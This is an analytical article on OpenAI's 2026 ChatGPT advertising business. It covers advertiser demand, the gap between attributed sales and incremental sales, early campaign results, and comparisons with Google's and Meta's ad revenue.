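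### How much room the ads had to grow

In March the spokesperson suggested that $100 million was only a small fraction of what ChatGPT's ads could earn, because so few eligible users saw them each day. If 85% of US users are eligible and 20% of all US users see an ad each day, reaching every eligible user daily would multiply revenue by 4.25, to more than $400 million a year. If the 20% refers only to eligible users, revenue would increase fivefold. Both estimates assume that OpenAI could show an ad to every eligible user every day without lowering the price.

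Many eligible users don't open ChatGPT every day. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 Free and Go users, 85 are eligible and 50 of those use ChatGPT on a given day. If 15 of the 50 discuss only subjects that OpenAI excludes or that no advertiser wants, 35 people could see an ad. If 17 already do, OpenAI can roughly double its daily reach but can't increase it fivefold to all 85. The true figures for daily use and suitable conversations would limit reach in the same way.

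OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT gives some idea of how many conversations might suit an ad. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reported that 21.4% of consumer requests involved writing and that advice had overtaken it as the most common use. Some writing requests, such as polishing an email to a landlord, don't suggest an obvious product to advertise. But a person writing a cover letter might welcome an ad for a job site, and people asking for advice are often about to choose something. The shift towards advice probably helped OpenAI sell ads, although some of that advice must concern health and other subjects where OpenAI doesn't allow ads.

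The advertisers' commitments support OpenAI's argument better than the percentages do. The 600 advertisers were spending $274,000 a day, or about $457 each, and at that pace each would take more than 14 months to spend $200,000. Some had probably joined only recently or agreed to smaller minimums. Even so, advertisers seem to have promised OpenAI more money than it was earning from the ads it showed.

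The price was unlikely to hold if OpenAI showed many more ads. Digiday compared ChatGPT with Netflix, which introduced ads in 2022 at CPMs of about $55 to $65 and was charging $20 to $30 within a year as it offered more ad space. If OpenAI had shown 4.25 times as many ads at a CPM of $25 instead of $60, its revenue would have risen by only 77%, to $177 million a year. However, lower prices attract new advertisers, which can push prices back up.

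The calculation also leaves out growth from showing people more than one ad a day, finding new users and opening new markets. OpenAI did find new users and open new markets. The $1 billion run rate of August 31 was more than twice what the 85/20 ratio implied. It equals about $2.7 million a day, enough to buy 46 million impressions at a $60 CPM or 110 million at $25. But OpenAI did not update its eligibility or daily reach figures in that announcement or give an average price, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from showing more ads to the original US users.

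OpenAI has continued to add ad space. By June it was testing a format that puts several advertisers in one sponsored box. The Keyword said this adds space without showing each user more ads, which is true only if the whole box counts as one ad. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

By November, however, OpenAI had more ad space than it could fill. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported agreements with two companies that help websites and apps sell advertising. In March OpenAI had probably been short of space for the ads that advertisers had promised to buy, but by November adding more of the same kind of space would not by itself bring in more money.

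## Advertiser demand and whether the ads work

OpenAI can fill its unused ad space only if more businesses want to advertise in ChatGPT or existing advertisers want to spend more. "Demand" for the ads can mean four different things:

- Interest: a business says it might advertise.
- Trial spending: it buys ads to find out how well they work.
- Repeat spending: it has seen the results of a trial and keeps buying.
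- Incremental sales: the ads bring in sales that it would not have made without them.

The main reason for an advertiser to keep paying for ads is the incremental sales they cause, which are an effect of the ads and not a form of demand for them. A business can be interested in ads without ever buying one, and it can spend for years on ads that achieve nothing if it credits them with sales that would have happened anyway.

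### Interest: the 80% of small businesses

An OpenAI spokesperson said in March that nearly 80% of small and medium-sized businesses had signaled interest in ChatGPT ads. Few of them could have been customers yet, because the minimum spend was still high and there was no self-serve tool.

The 80% figure means little unless we know which businesses OpenAI counted. The United States has tens of millions of small businesses, and 80% of them had certainly not contacted the company. The figure would be remarkable for a representative sample, less surprising among businesses that already paid for ChatGPT, and almost guaranteed among those that had accepted OpenAI's invitation on its website to sign up for news about the ads. The wording of the question also matters, because a business that says it would "consider" advertising hasn't committed to buying any.

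By October, OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers worldwide. Even if all of them were small American businesses, they would make up less than 1% of the small businesses in the country. The March claim could still be true, but few of the interested businesses had become customers.

### Trial spending: from 600 advertisers to 100,000

The 600 advertisers in the March test had agreed to spend money, but many wanted experience with the ads more than sales. In Digiday's *Marketers join OpenAI’s ad pilot, nudged by FOMO*, Andy Lopez of the paint company BEHR said he wanted to build skills early so that his team was not "trying to catch up". In AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026), Robert Tadros, who runs the agency Impressive, said that "the upside is in being first, not being efficient". Advertisers with that motive may keep spending for a while even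 if the ads sell nothing.

Some advertisers could not spend all they had promised. Mindgruve (2026), a marketing agency in the closed test, wrote that OpenAI had first looked for advertisers willing to spend $1 million. OpenAI then told the agency that some subjects did not come up often enough in ChatGPT for the agency to spend its whole budget.

The number of advertisers grew from about 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Much of this growth probably came from making the ads easier to buy. OpenAI had dropped its minimum spend in May, and on August 31 it opened self-serve buying in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

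Average spending per advertiser fell as the number of advertisers rose. In March, 600 advertisers spent an average of about $457 a day each. At the end of August, 20,000 advertisers and a $1 billion run rate work out to about $137 a day each. If 100,000 advertisers produced the $2 billion run rate that Friar gave for the period before the holidays, the average was about $55 a day.

The average doesn't show how spending is divided among advertisers. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 advertisers in August each spent $2,000 a day and the other 19,000 each spent $37. If all the small advertisers left, OpenAI would lose 95% of its advertisers but only about a quarter of its ad revenue. OpenAI also didn't explain whether the "tens of thousands of advertisers" it mentioned in August included businesses that had tried the ads once and stopped.

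### Repeat spending

OpenAI's August announcement did not give the share of advertisers still buying several months after their first campaign, which would best show repeat spending. One online shop, advised by the marketing agency Common Thread Collective, raised its spending from $7 a day to more than $1,000 a day in about a month, according to Search Engine Journal. The web host Hostinger spent nearly $70,000, but its head of paid search grew more cautious. He found that ads for specific uses did better than broad messages, and that visitor quality varied.

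Growth in total revenue is weaker evidence, because trial campaigns by new advertisers also raise revenue. Search Engine Journal describes $500 test campaigns as common early on. If 80,000 new advertisers each spent $500 over two months and never returned, they would add $240 million to OpenAI's annualized revenue. That is only about a quarter of the rise from $1 billion to $2 billion, so some advertisers must have spent far more than $500. They may have been returning customers or large companies running large trials.

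### How advertisers measure results

During the first weeks, advertisers received little more than the name of their campaign and its impressions and clicks, according to The Next Web's *The other side of ads in ChatGPT* (2026). They now have four main ways to measure results:

- Clicks: OpenAI counts them, and advertisers can add a tag to the ad's web address so that their own software recognizes the visits.
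- Pixel: a small piece of code on the advertiser's website tells OpenAI when a visitor buys something or signs up.
- Conversions API: the advertiser's server sends OpenAI a record of the sale directly, which can work even when a browser blocks the pixel.
- Holdout experiment: the advertiser shows ads to one group of people or regions but not to a similar group, and compares their total sales.

OpenAI introduced the pixel and the Conversions API in the spring. Both help advertisers credit sales to ads the buyer saw or clicked. An advertiser can choose to count sales made within 7, 14 or 30 days of a click, according to Top Growth Marketing, which sells advertising services. If someone clicks on June 1 and buys on June 20, the ad gets credit only under the 30-day setting. An advertiser can therefore report better results by choosing a longer period, even if it sells nothing more.

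In August, OpenAI also began reporting sales to people who had seen an ad within the past day but had not clicked it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* that OpenAI does not use these sales for bidding or billing. Rijo also notes that attribution can show that an ad was on the path to a sale, but only a comparison with people who didn't see the ad can show whether the sale would have happened anyway.

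### How an ad gets credit for sales it did not cause

Suppose a shop can divide 400,000 people who ask ChatGPT about camping into two equal groups at random, and shows an ad for its tents to only one group. The figures are invented:

| | Shown the ad | Not shown the ad |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Clicks | 2,000 | 0 |
| Sales credited to the ad | 60 | 0 |
| All tent sales | 420 | 400 |

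At $3 a click, the ads cost $6,000, or $100 for each of the 60 credited sales. If the shop makes $150 on a tent before advertising costs, the campaign seems to have earned it $3,000. But the people who saw the ad bought only 20 more tents than those who didn't, so each additional sale cost $300 and the shop lost $3,000. At least 40 of the 60 credited buyers would have bought a tent anyway. Some had probably already chosen one and clicked the ad because it was a convenient link.

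ChatGPT ads could be prone to this error because OpenAI shows them to people whose conversations suggest interest in a product, and some of those people would buy it anyway. Search ads have a similar problem when a company pays to appear above its own website in searches for its name. Newton Baby, a crib mattress maker, stopped buying such ads with the help of holdout tests, according to AdExchanger.

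Attribution can also give an ad too little credit. If someone sees a ChatGPT ad, remembers the shop and finds it through Google two days later, Google may get the credit. BlueAlpha's *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* (2026) gives examples of both errors on other platforms. The ad company AppLovin reported sales worth 4.77 times what the drinks brand Cann spent, but BlueAlpha measured no additional sales. For the film service MUBI, Meta reported 66 new subscribers and BlueAlpha measured 835. BlueAlpha sells this kind of measurement, so it benefits when advertisers distrust the platforms' figures.

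Holdouts are expensive. A company that stops advertising in part of the country may lose sales there, as Newton Baby told AdExchanger. Holdouts also need many buyers. In the tent example, if the ad did nothing, two groups of that size would still differ by 20 sales or more about half the time by chance. If the shop made the test ten times larger and found 4,200 sales against 4,000, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the ads would have cost $60,000.

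### Clicks compared with search ads

In March, eMarketer reported that advertisers were seeing click rates as low as 0.91% in chatbots, compared with 6.4% for Google search. According to Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’*, the 0.91% came from a single Adthena client, and the 6.4% was a benchmark for that client's sector.

Larger samples gave even lower rates. The web analytics company Similarweb found that users clicked on 0.68% of ChatGPT ads, with the best brands reaching 1.57%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026). Similarweb compared the average favorably with 0.35% for display ads, the banners and pictures on ordinary websites. WebFX (2026), an agency that sells advertising services, reported a US rate of 0.73% in figures up to mid-September. That is about a ninth of the 6.64% median for Google search, though WebFX noted that the two figures use different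 definitions.

A low click rate does not prove that the ads fail. A search engine gives people links to choose from, while ChatGPT may already have answered the question before the user reaches the ad. An advertiser that pays by the click also has more reason to care about what happens after the click than about the click rate. *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast* (Osmundson, 2026) advised advertisers to judge the channel by sales and qualified leads (likely customers who have made contact), because cheap clicks and comparisons with search can mislead.

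### What happened after the click

Several companies that sell marketing services have published small tests of ChatGPT ads. Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads: High Potential, Low Performance* (2026) reported a test that GrowthLine ran for a client. Workshop Digital paid for its own test and described the results in *ChatGPT Ads: What We Learned From Our First B2B Test* (2026). Choice OMG, a Canadian agency, and Cleverly, which finds sales leads for businesses, shared their results in MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*.

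| Agency | Clicks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GrowthLine | 314 | One lead, at a cost of $2,550 |
| Workshop Digital | About 700 | No qualified leads |
| Choice OMG | 60 | No interested buyers |
| Cleverly | 57 | No conversions |

Together they got one lead from about 1,130 clicks. WebFX cites another test in which one advertiser converted 0.21% of its ChatGPT clicks and 3.71% of its Google search clicks. Those 1,130 clicks would have produced about 42 conversions at the search rate and two or three at the ChatGPT rate. The tests counted different things as success, and agencies with disappointing results may have been more likely to report them. But if the ads worked as well as search, getting only one lead from 1,130 clicks would be unlikely.

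Several of the poor results came from companies selling to other businesses. Their customers can take months to decide, so a short test may end before they do. Many of the people these companies want to reach may also use ChatGPT through an ad-free Business or Enterprise plan. Search Engine Journal reported that the marketer Floyd Blaikie identified 146 organizations behind the 336 clicks on one such campaign, and only five were the kind of customer the advertiser wanted.

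Other advertisers did better. Common Thread Collective credited its client's $9,620 in ads with $19,000 to $38,000 in sales, depending on the attribution method. That is two to four times the spending, but Search Engine Journal also reports a return of 3.3 to 6.8 times, which doesn't match those totals.

Jotform, which makes online forms, turned more than 10% of clicks on its ChatGPT ads into sign-ups, and each sign-up cost about 30% less than one from paid search, according to OpenAI's *Jotform builds a new discovery and acquisition playbook*. OpenAI chose this example to sell ads, and signing up for an online tool is a much smaller step than buying something like a tent. Natural Intelligence, which runs financial comparison sites, credits ChatGPT ads with more than 1% of its finance conversions, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*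 (2026). None of these results shows how many customers would have come without the ads.

### The complaints and OpenAI's replies

Three days before OpenAI announced its $100 million run rate, Search Engine Roundtable's *First ChatGPT Ads Share Little Data To Advertisers* (2026) quoted an article by The Information about early buyers. Two agency executives said they had been unable to prove that the ads had produced measurable business results for their clients. This doesn't show that the ads failed, because the executives had only impression and click data, which was not enough to prove success. Buyers also had to place orders by phone, email and spreadsheet.

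In May, while promoting the pixel and the Conversions API, OpenAI conceded part of the complaint by calling better measurement "one of the most requested capabilities" of the test. By June, some Australian agencies were satisfied, and AdNews declared the measurement gap closed in a headline. The new tools closed a gap in reporting by letting advertisers connect an ad to a sale, but that connection does not show that the ad caused the sale. Marketing Brew's *Advertisers testing ChatGPT are eager for more campaign control and measurement tools* reported that ButcherBox, a meat delivery company still testing the ads, said its main questions were incrementality and scale. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company planned to expand measurement and campaign controls.

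In late August, agencies complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results from the ads. Cleverly's chief executive, Nicholas Verity, had paused his campaign after OpenAI reported 57 clicks and Google Analytics, which counts visits to a website, showed fewer than 20. He suspected that OpenAI's numbers were unreliable or that the company was counting some people twice.

Clicks can also go missing for innocent reasons, such as people leaving before a page loads or blocking analytics software. In OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*, a success story about a software company, more than 70% of clicks became website visits, so up to 30% may have gone missing even there. But Verity lost about two-thirds. Another agency founder found more visits than clicks in some cases and fewer in others. OpenAI's automated ad checks could explain some of the extra visits, because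 analytics software may record them as visits from ads. OpenAI says it does not charge for these checks.

Days later, OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate and gave two examples of success. One online shop had earned three times its ad spending over 28 days, and a technology partner had found that more than 80% of visits from the ads came from new customers. OpenAI named neither company and did not explain how either had measured its results.

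### Evidence of incremental sales

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) summarized results from named advertisers that OpenAI published in October. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer through ChatGPT ads than through paid search. This was an attributed result, and Rijo noted that it omitted the amount spent, the dates and the number of customers. Triple Whale, which tracks advertising results, reported that 93% of Portland Leather's visitors from the ads were new. That is a good sign, but some of them might have found the company without an ad.

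The result for Dose, a wellness brand, is closer to what advertisers need. WorkMagic, which sells measurement services and works with OpenAI, reported a statistically significant increase in sales, one that chance alone would rarely produce. It also reported that 67% of the additional purchases came from new customers. The summary omits the size of the increase and the cost of the ads, so the ads may have lost money even if they did increase sales.

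The broadest comparison comes from INCRMNTAL, which also sells measurement and became an OpenAI partner. In May, it compared the cost of an additional customer action across several advertisers over 30 days, using an index on which lower is better. ChatGPT ads scored 91, slightly better than Google's 101 but more than twice social media's 42.

INCRMNTAL stressed that it had measured only $1 million of spending on ChatGPT ads, against $27 million on Google. It did not give a margin of error or explain how it separated additional actions from those that would have happened anyway, so a lead of ten points could easily be noise. Measured by attribution, ChatGPT ads looked much worse, costing $142.68 per conversion against $38.76 for search. INCRMNTAL argued that the results reversed because people who sign up through ChatGPT are more likely to then do what the advertiser wants. That would make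 them better customers, but they might have signed up without the ad.

Meta's ads have a much longer record than ChatGPT's. Haus' *The Meta Report* drew on 640 experiments and found that Meta's ads raised the result each advertiser cared about most, such as revenue or new customers, by an average of 19%. Haus sells these experiments. The advertisers spent an average of $14 million a year on Meta, so small businesses may see different results. In October, OpenAI named Haus among the partners helping it explore experiments that compare regions with and without ChatGPT ads.

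## How $100 million compares with Google's and Meta's advertising

Google earned $294.7 billion from advertising in 2025. That was nearly three-quarters of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which MediaPost's *YouTube Revenue Topped $60B In 2025, Ad Spend Rose 9%* reports as $402.8 billion. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned $196.2 billion from ads (PPC Land, 2026), almost all of its $201 billion in revenue for the year (Meta, 2026).

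| ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue | Share of Google's 2025 ad revenue | Time Google took to earn it | Share of Meta's 2025 ad revenue | Time Meta took to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (March 2026) | 0.03% | 3 hours | 0.05% | 4.5 hours |
| $2 billion (before the 2026 holidays) | 0.7% | 2.5 days | 1.0% | 3.7 days |

Google's ad revenue for July to September 2026 was $82.0 billion, up 11% from a year earlier, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Meta's rose 26% to $63.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Those totals average about $891 million a day for Google and $685 million for Meta. Google took in as much ad revenue in about nine minutes, and Meta in less than 12, as ChatGPT did in a day at its pace of $2 billion a year.

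### Why the comparison is uneven

The $100 million was a run rate, while the 2025 totals are audited full-year revenue. By March 26, OpenAI had probably collected $6 million to $12 million from ads, equal to 11 to 22 minutes of Google's 2025 sales. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that the 2026 quarterly figures are unaudited. Alphabet has to file those figures with US regulators, but OpenAI does not have to file its own.

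OpenAI was selling ads only in the United States. If half of Google's ad revenue came from there, $100 million would be 0.07% of that half, which is double the worldwide percentage but still tiny.

PPC Land (2026) divides Google's ad revenue for the second quarter of 2026 into $63.3 billion from Search, $11.1 billion from YouTube and $7.3 billion from ads on other companies' websites and apps. ChatGPT's ads are most like search ads, since both respond to something the user has just typed. Google Search earned $63.35 billion in the third quarter. If that revenue is scaled up to a year, ChatGPT's $2 billion annual pace is about 0.8% of it.

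Google also pays some of its ad revenue to other companies, including websites that carry its ads and browsers that send it searches. These payments came to $16.4 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting them leaves $65.6 billion, only slightly more than Meta's ad revenue.

The age of each company's ad business makes the largest difference. By March 2026, OpenAI had been selling ads for six weeks, while Google had sold them since 2000 and Facebook for about two decades. Comparing revenue per user, revenue per search, and revenue at the same age removes some of these differences.

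### Revenue per user

Meta had 3.58 billion daily users in December 2025, according to TheWrap's *Meta Q4 Earnings Up 11%, Top Wall Street Expectations*, so it earned about $55 in ad revenue per daily user that year. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned $17.32 from each of its 3.64 billion daily users, or about 19 cents a day.

OpenAI does not publish how many people use the Free and Go tiers each day. At $2 billion a year, ChatGPT would match Meta's third-quarter rate per daily user only if it had 29 million daily users, and it almost certainly has many more. If 200 million people used the Free and Go tiers on an average day, OpenAI would earn $10 a year from each, about a seventh of what Meta earns.

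Most of the gap comes from how many ads people see. At a CPM of $25, ChatGPT earns 2.5 cents per impression, so it would have to show each daily user seven or eight ads a day to earn 19 cents per user. At the average CPMs Digiday cited for Instagram and Facebook, both below $8, Meta would need roughly 25 to 40 ads. Meta can show that many because people scroll through its feeds for long periods. In March, fewer than one in five ChatGPT users saw even one ad on a given day.

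OpenAI could raise its ad load, but probably not to Meta's level. A person who asks how to remove a stain may leave after one answer, and OpenAI has promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

Revenue per user is only a rough comparison. Meta's user count includes people who use WhatsApp and see no ads, and many of its users live in countries where ads are cheap. Its American users bring in far more revenue than the worldwide average. All of ChatGPT's ads were in the United States in March, so the gap was even wider than that average suggests.

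### Revenue per search or prompt

Google, which rarely discloses its search volume, said in March 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. At its latest pace, Google Search brings in about $250 billion a year, or at most 5 cents a search. The true figure is lower because people search more now and because the revenue includes ads in Gmail, Maps and Google's app store.

Adthena found ads in about 0.8% of ChatGPT responses in a February test, which is the best starting point for an estimate. At that rate, a thousand responses would contain eight ads and earn 48 cents at a $60 CPM. That is about 0.05 cents a response, or a hundredth of Google's 5 cents. To earn 5 cents a response, ChatGPT would need ads on five out of every six responses at a $60 CPM, or two ads on every response at a $25 CPM.

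Adthena's sample was small and early, so ChatGPT may now earn several times as much per response. Someone choosing a tent might also send ChatGPT five messages in place of one Google search. At February's rate, those five responses would earn about a quarter of a cent, which is still only a twentieth of Google's figure for one search.

### Revenue at the same age

Two days after OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate, John Battelle, a journalist who wrote a history of Google's rise, estimated that ChatGPT's ads would bring in about $500 million in their first full year. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), he put first-year revenue, adjusted for inflation, at $169 million for AdWords, Google's system for selling search ads, and $80 million for ads in Facebook's News Feed. By these estimates, ChatGPT's first-year ad revenue would be about three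 times Google's and six times Facebook's.

Battelle does not name his sources for the older figures or say how he adjusted them, but both are close to the companies' total revenue for a calendar year. Google's revenue in 2001 was $86.4 million, according to the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, or roughly $165 million in 2026 dollars. Facebook's revenue in 2006 was about $48 million, or $80 million in 2026 dollars.

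Google launched AdWords in October 2000, so 2001 is a reasonable first year, but about $19 million of that year's revenue came from licensing its search engine to other companies. Excluding that money, Google's first-year ad revenue was about $130 million in 2026 dollars, which makes ChatGPT's lead slightly larger.

The Facebook comparison is much weaker. Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006, when most of that year's revenue period was already over. It opened its self-serve ad system in November 2007 and began putting its "sponsored stories" in News Feed only in 2012. The starting date changes the result completely:

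| Starting point for Facebook | First-year revenue | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed launches (2006) | $48 million | About $80 million |
| Self-serve ads launch (first full year, 2008) | $272 million | More than $400 million |
| Sponsored stories enter News Feed (2012) | $4.3 billion from all ads | About $6 billion |

The 2012 figure is not a fair first-year comparison either, because Facebook had been selling ads elsewhere on its site for years. The self-serve launch is probably the best match for an ad platform that had just opened to ordinary businesses. By that measure, Battelle's $500 million for ChatGPT is only slightly ahead of Facebook's figure.

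But $500 million now looks too low for ChatGPT, whose ad business has reached a $2 billion annual pace since Battelle wrote. If the run rate rose steadily from $1 billion at the end of August to $2 billion at the end of November, OpenAI earned about $370 million in those three months. With the roughly $240 million it earned from late March to August, the total would have passed $600 million. Another ten weeks at $2 billion a year would bring it to about $1 billion by the first anniversary on February 9, 2027.

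This estimate depends on OpenAI's own run rates. AdClarity's lower outside estimate would mean a smaller total, perhaps closer to Battelle's.

ChatGPT's record start owes a lot to the size of its audience. Facebook had about 12 million users at the end of 2006, so its $80 million in 2026 dollars was almost $7 per user. At $500 million, ChatGPT would match that only if it had 75 million users, but it already had hundreds of millions when the ads began. The comparison is somewhat harsh on ChatGPT because many of those users could not see ads in the first year.

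OpenAI could also copy methods that Google had to develop. Google first sold AdWords by the impression and introduced an auction for clicks in February 2002, 16 months after launch. OpenAI let advertisers bid for clicks within about three months, and many advertisers already knew how such auctions worked.

### Whether ChatGPT can repeat their growth

ChatGPT's ad revenue could grow rapidly because it already has the audience, shows few ads and has only recently opened many of its markets. Google's revenue grew 71-fold in its early years, from $86.4 million in 2001 to $6.1 billion in 2005. The same growth from $500 million would take ChatGPT's ad revenue to about $35 billion a year.

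Battelle objects that Google and Facebook grew while companies were moving their advertising online. He writes that digital channels received less than 5% of corporate marketing budgets in 2001 and about 6% in 2006, but now receive more than 70% of total ad spending. Google and Meta together have more than half of the digital market, and with Amazon and Apple the share is 63%. OpenAI therefore has to compete for budgets that are already online against established companies with more data, money and experience.

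This is not much of an obstacle at ChatGPT's present size. If Google and Meta have just over half of digital advertising, ChatGPT's share of the market is about 0.2% at an annual pace of $2 billion. That pace is about $0.5 billion a quarter, while Google's and Meta's combined ad revenue was $20.8 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. OpenAI's ad revenue could grow several times over if it won some of the money advertisers add each year, even if none of them spent less on Google or Meta.

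Even $35 billion would be about 6% of what Google and Meta now earn from ads in a year. The objection is more serious if OpenAI has to grow faster than Google did, as its forecasts to investors require. Battelle calculated that matching Google's first five years would leave OpenAI $67 billion short of its projections, and he thought OpenAI would have to take significant share from both Google and Meta to close the gap.

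### Has ChatGPT taken money from search ads?

Growth in Google's search revenue slowed during 2026, the year ChatGPT began selling ads. It was 17% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported 19% for the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17% for the second (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Growth fell to 12% in the third quarter.

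ChatGPT's ads are too small to explain that drop. Google Search had about $56.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, so the fall from 17% growth to 12% cost it about $2.8 billion in the same quarter of 2026. In the middle of that quarter, ChatGPT's ad business was running at about $1 billion a year, or $250 million a quarter. Even if all of that had come from Google Search, it would account for less than a tenth of the slowdown.

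ChatGPT could also hurt Google, even without showing ads, by answering questions that people would otherwise have typed into Google. But Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's results can't show whether it would have grown even faster without ChatGPT.

Some advertisers have cut their search budgets. *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) relays a New York Times interview with Marshall Evans, a marketer who works with small businesses. Evans had cut one client's spending on Google search ads from $2,000 a month to $500. He blamed the space that AI answers take up in Google's results and moved the money to platforms such as Reddit and the streaming service Tubi. This example covers only one client, and Landymore does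 not mention any of the money going to ChatGPT.

Landymore also writes that fewer people are clicking on Google's ads. But Alphabet's quarterly filing, as reported by Rijo, shows that total paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter and the average price per click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% growth in revenue. Growth in clicks was slowing, since they had risen 11% over the first nine months of the year. People may also be clicking on ads in a smaller share of their searches.

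Landymore's other warning sign is that search ads fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. Search revenue was still growing, but revenue from Google's cloud business doubled to $30.7 billion. If the cloud business had grown by 12% too, search would have made up more than 55% of the total.

There is even less sign of advertisers leaving Meta. It showed 10% more ads in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

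### How Google and Meta sell ads around their own AI

Google's search engine has two AI features. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the usual links, and AI Mode lets people search through conversation, much as they would in ChatGPT. In late October 2026, Google began showing ads alongside AI Mode searches worldwide, after testing them in the United States.

These searches earn Google less than ordinary ones. Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, blamed "lower monetization" in AI Mode for the slowdown in search revenue, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell nearly 10% after the results. Schindler argued that AI Mode would pay off because it reaches people early in their decisions and because people would not otherwise have made most of its searches.

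Both of Schindler's statements can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose Google handles 100 ordinary searches and earns 5 cents from each, for a total of $5. It then introduces AI Mode, which earns 1 cent a search and gets 20 searches:

| Where the 20 AI Mode searches come from | Ordinary searches left | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 are new | 100 | $5.20 |
| 11 are new and 9 replace ordinary searches | 91 | $4.75 |
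| All 20 replace ordinary searches | 80 | $4.20 |

In the middle row, Google earns less than before even though most AI Mode searches are incremental. Whether AI Mode helps or hurts Google therefore depends on what share of these searches is incremental and how much less they earn. Schindler gave neither figure.

Google has far more advertisers than OpenAI and decades of experience in matching ads to what people type, but it still earns less when it answers in a conversation than it does from regular search. That suggests the conversational format is part of the reason ChatGPT earns so little per response. However, the worldwide ads in AI Mode are new, and Google may learn to make more from them.

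Google also has a direct rival to ChatGPT in its Gemini app, which Pichai said in October had reached 1 billion users. If Google keeps ads out of Gemini, people who dislike ChatGPT's ads will have another free chatbot.

Meta has so far used AI mainly to improve the ads in its existing apps. According to PPC Land, better ad ranking, automated campaigns and ad-making tools helped increase conversions in late 2025. Meta also doubled the computing cluster that trains GEM, the AI model it uses to rank ads. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose their Facebook and Instagram ads in most countries, so it can profit from those conversations without putting ads in them.

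Meta may also become a more direct competitor. In the third quarter of 2026 it launched Muse, its AI agent, and Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called "our first frontier model" (Meta (2026)). If people ask Muse for help with shopping, Meta could sell advertisers access to those requests, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT.

Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, so it can afford to wait for its AI products to earn more. Meta is less able to wait because it spent $34.9 billion on data centers and other long-term investments in the quarter, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative $2.1 billion.

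## Whether advertising can pay for free ChatGPT

Google can subsidize its AI products with profits from search, but OpenAI has no older business to draw on, and it has presented ads as a way to keep ChatGPT free. When OpenAI announced the ads in January 2026, it said they would let more people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Five days later, Friar told a panel in Davos that OpenAI's mission was to benefit all of humanity, not just "humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

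The argument depends on four premises:

- Free use of ChatGPT is costly.
- Many users will not pay for a subscription.
- Ads can raise enough money to cover those users.
- OpenAI will use the money to widen access.

### What a free user costs

OpenAI does not publish the cost of serving a free user, so any estimate must start from its total computing bill. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put that bill at more than $9 billion in 2025. Dividing it among the 1 billion people who now use ChatGPT each week gives more than $9 per person per year.

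Only part of the $9 billion went to serving free users. The rest paid for training new models and for serving subscribers and API customers. If free use took up a third, which is only a guess, it cost $3 a person.

The cost has probably risen since then. According to the same article, OpenAI's computing had roughly tripled every year since 2023. If the bill tripled again in 2026 and free users still accounted for a third of it, each free user would cost about $9 a year. A reasonable range is $3 to $9 a year, or $3 billion to $9 billion for a billion people. The estimate is rough, partly because the article treats OpenAI's year-end run rate as its 2025 revenue, and the computing figure could also be a year-end rate.

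The cost also varies widely from user to user. Someone who asks two questions a month costs almost nothing, while a student who uses ChatGPT for hours every day may cost many times the average. OpenAI can control this cost by limiting how many messages free users send.

### Users who will not pay

The vast majority of ChatGPT's weekly users use it for free, according to *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026). If OpenAI closed the free plan, some of them would subscribe and others would switch to a free rival such as Gemini.

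Friar spoke of people who can't pay, while Altman had earlier spoken of people who don't want to. Advertisers mostly want to reach the second group, because an office worker who finds $8 a month too much for occasional questions may still buy a tent or a holiday, but someone who can't afford $8 is unlikely to. Ads can support the poorest users only if OpenAI earns more from better-off users than it spends on serving them, and uses the difference to serve the rest.

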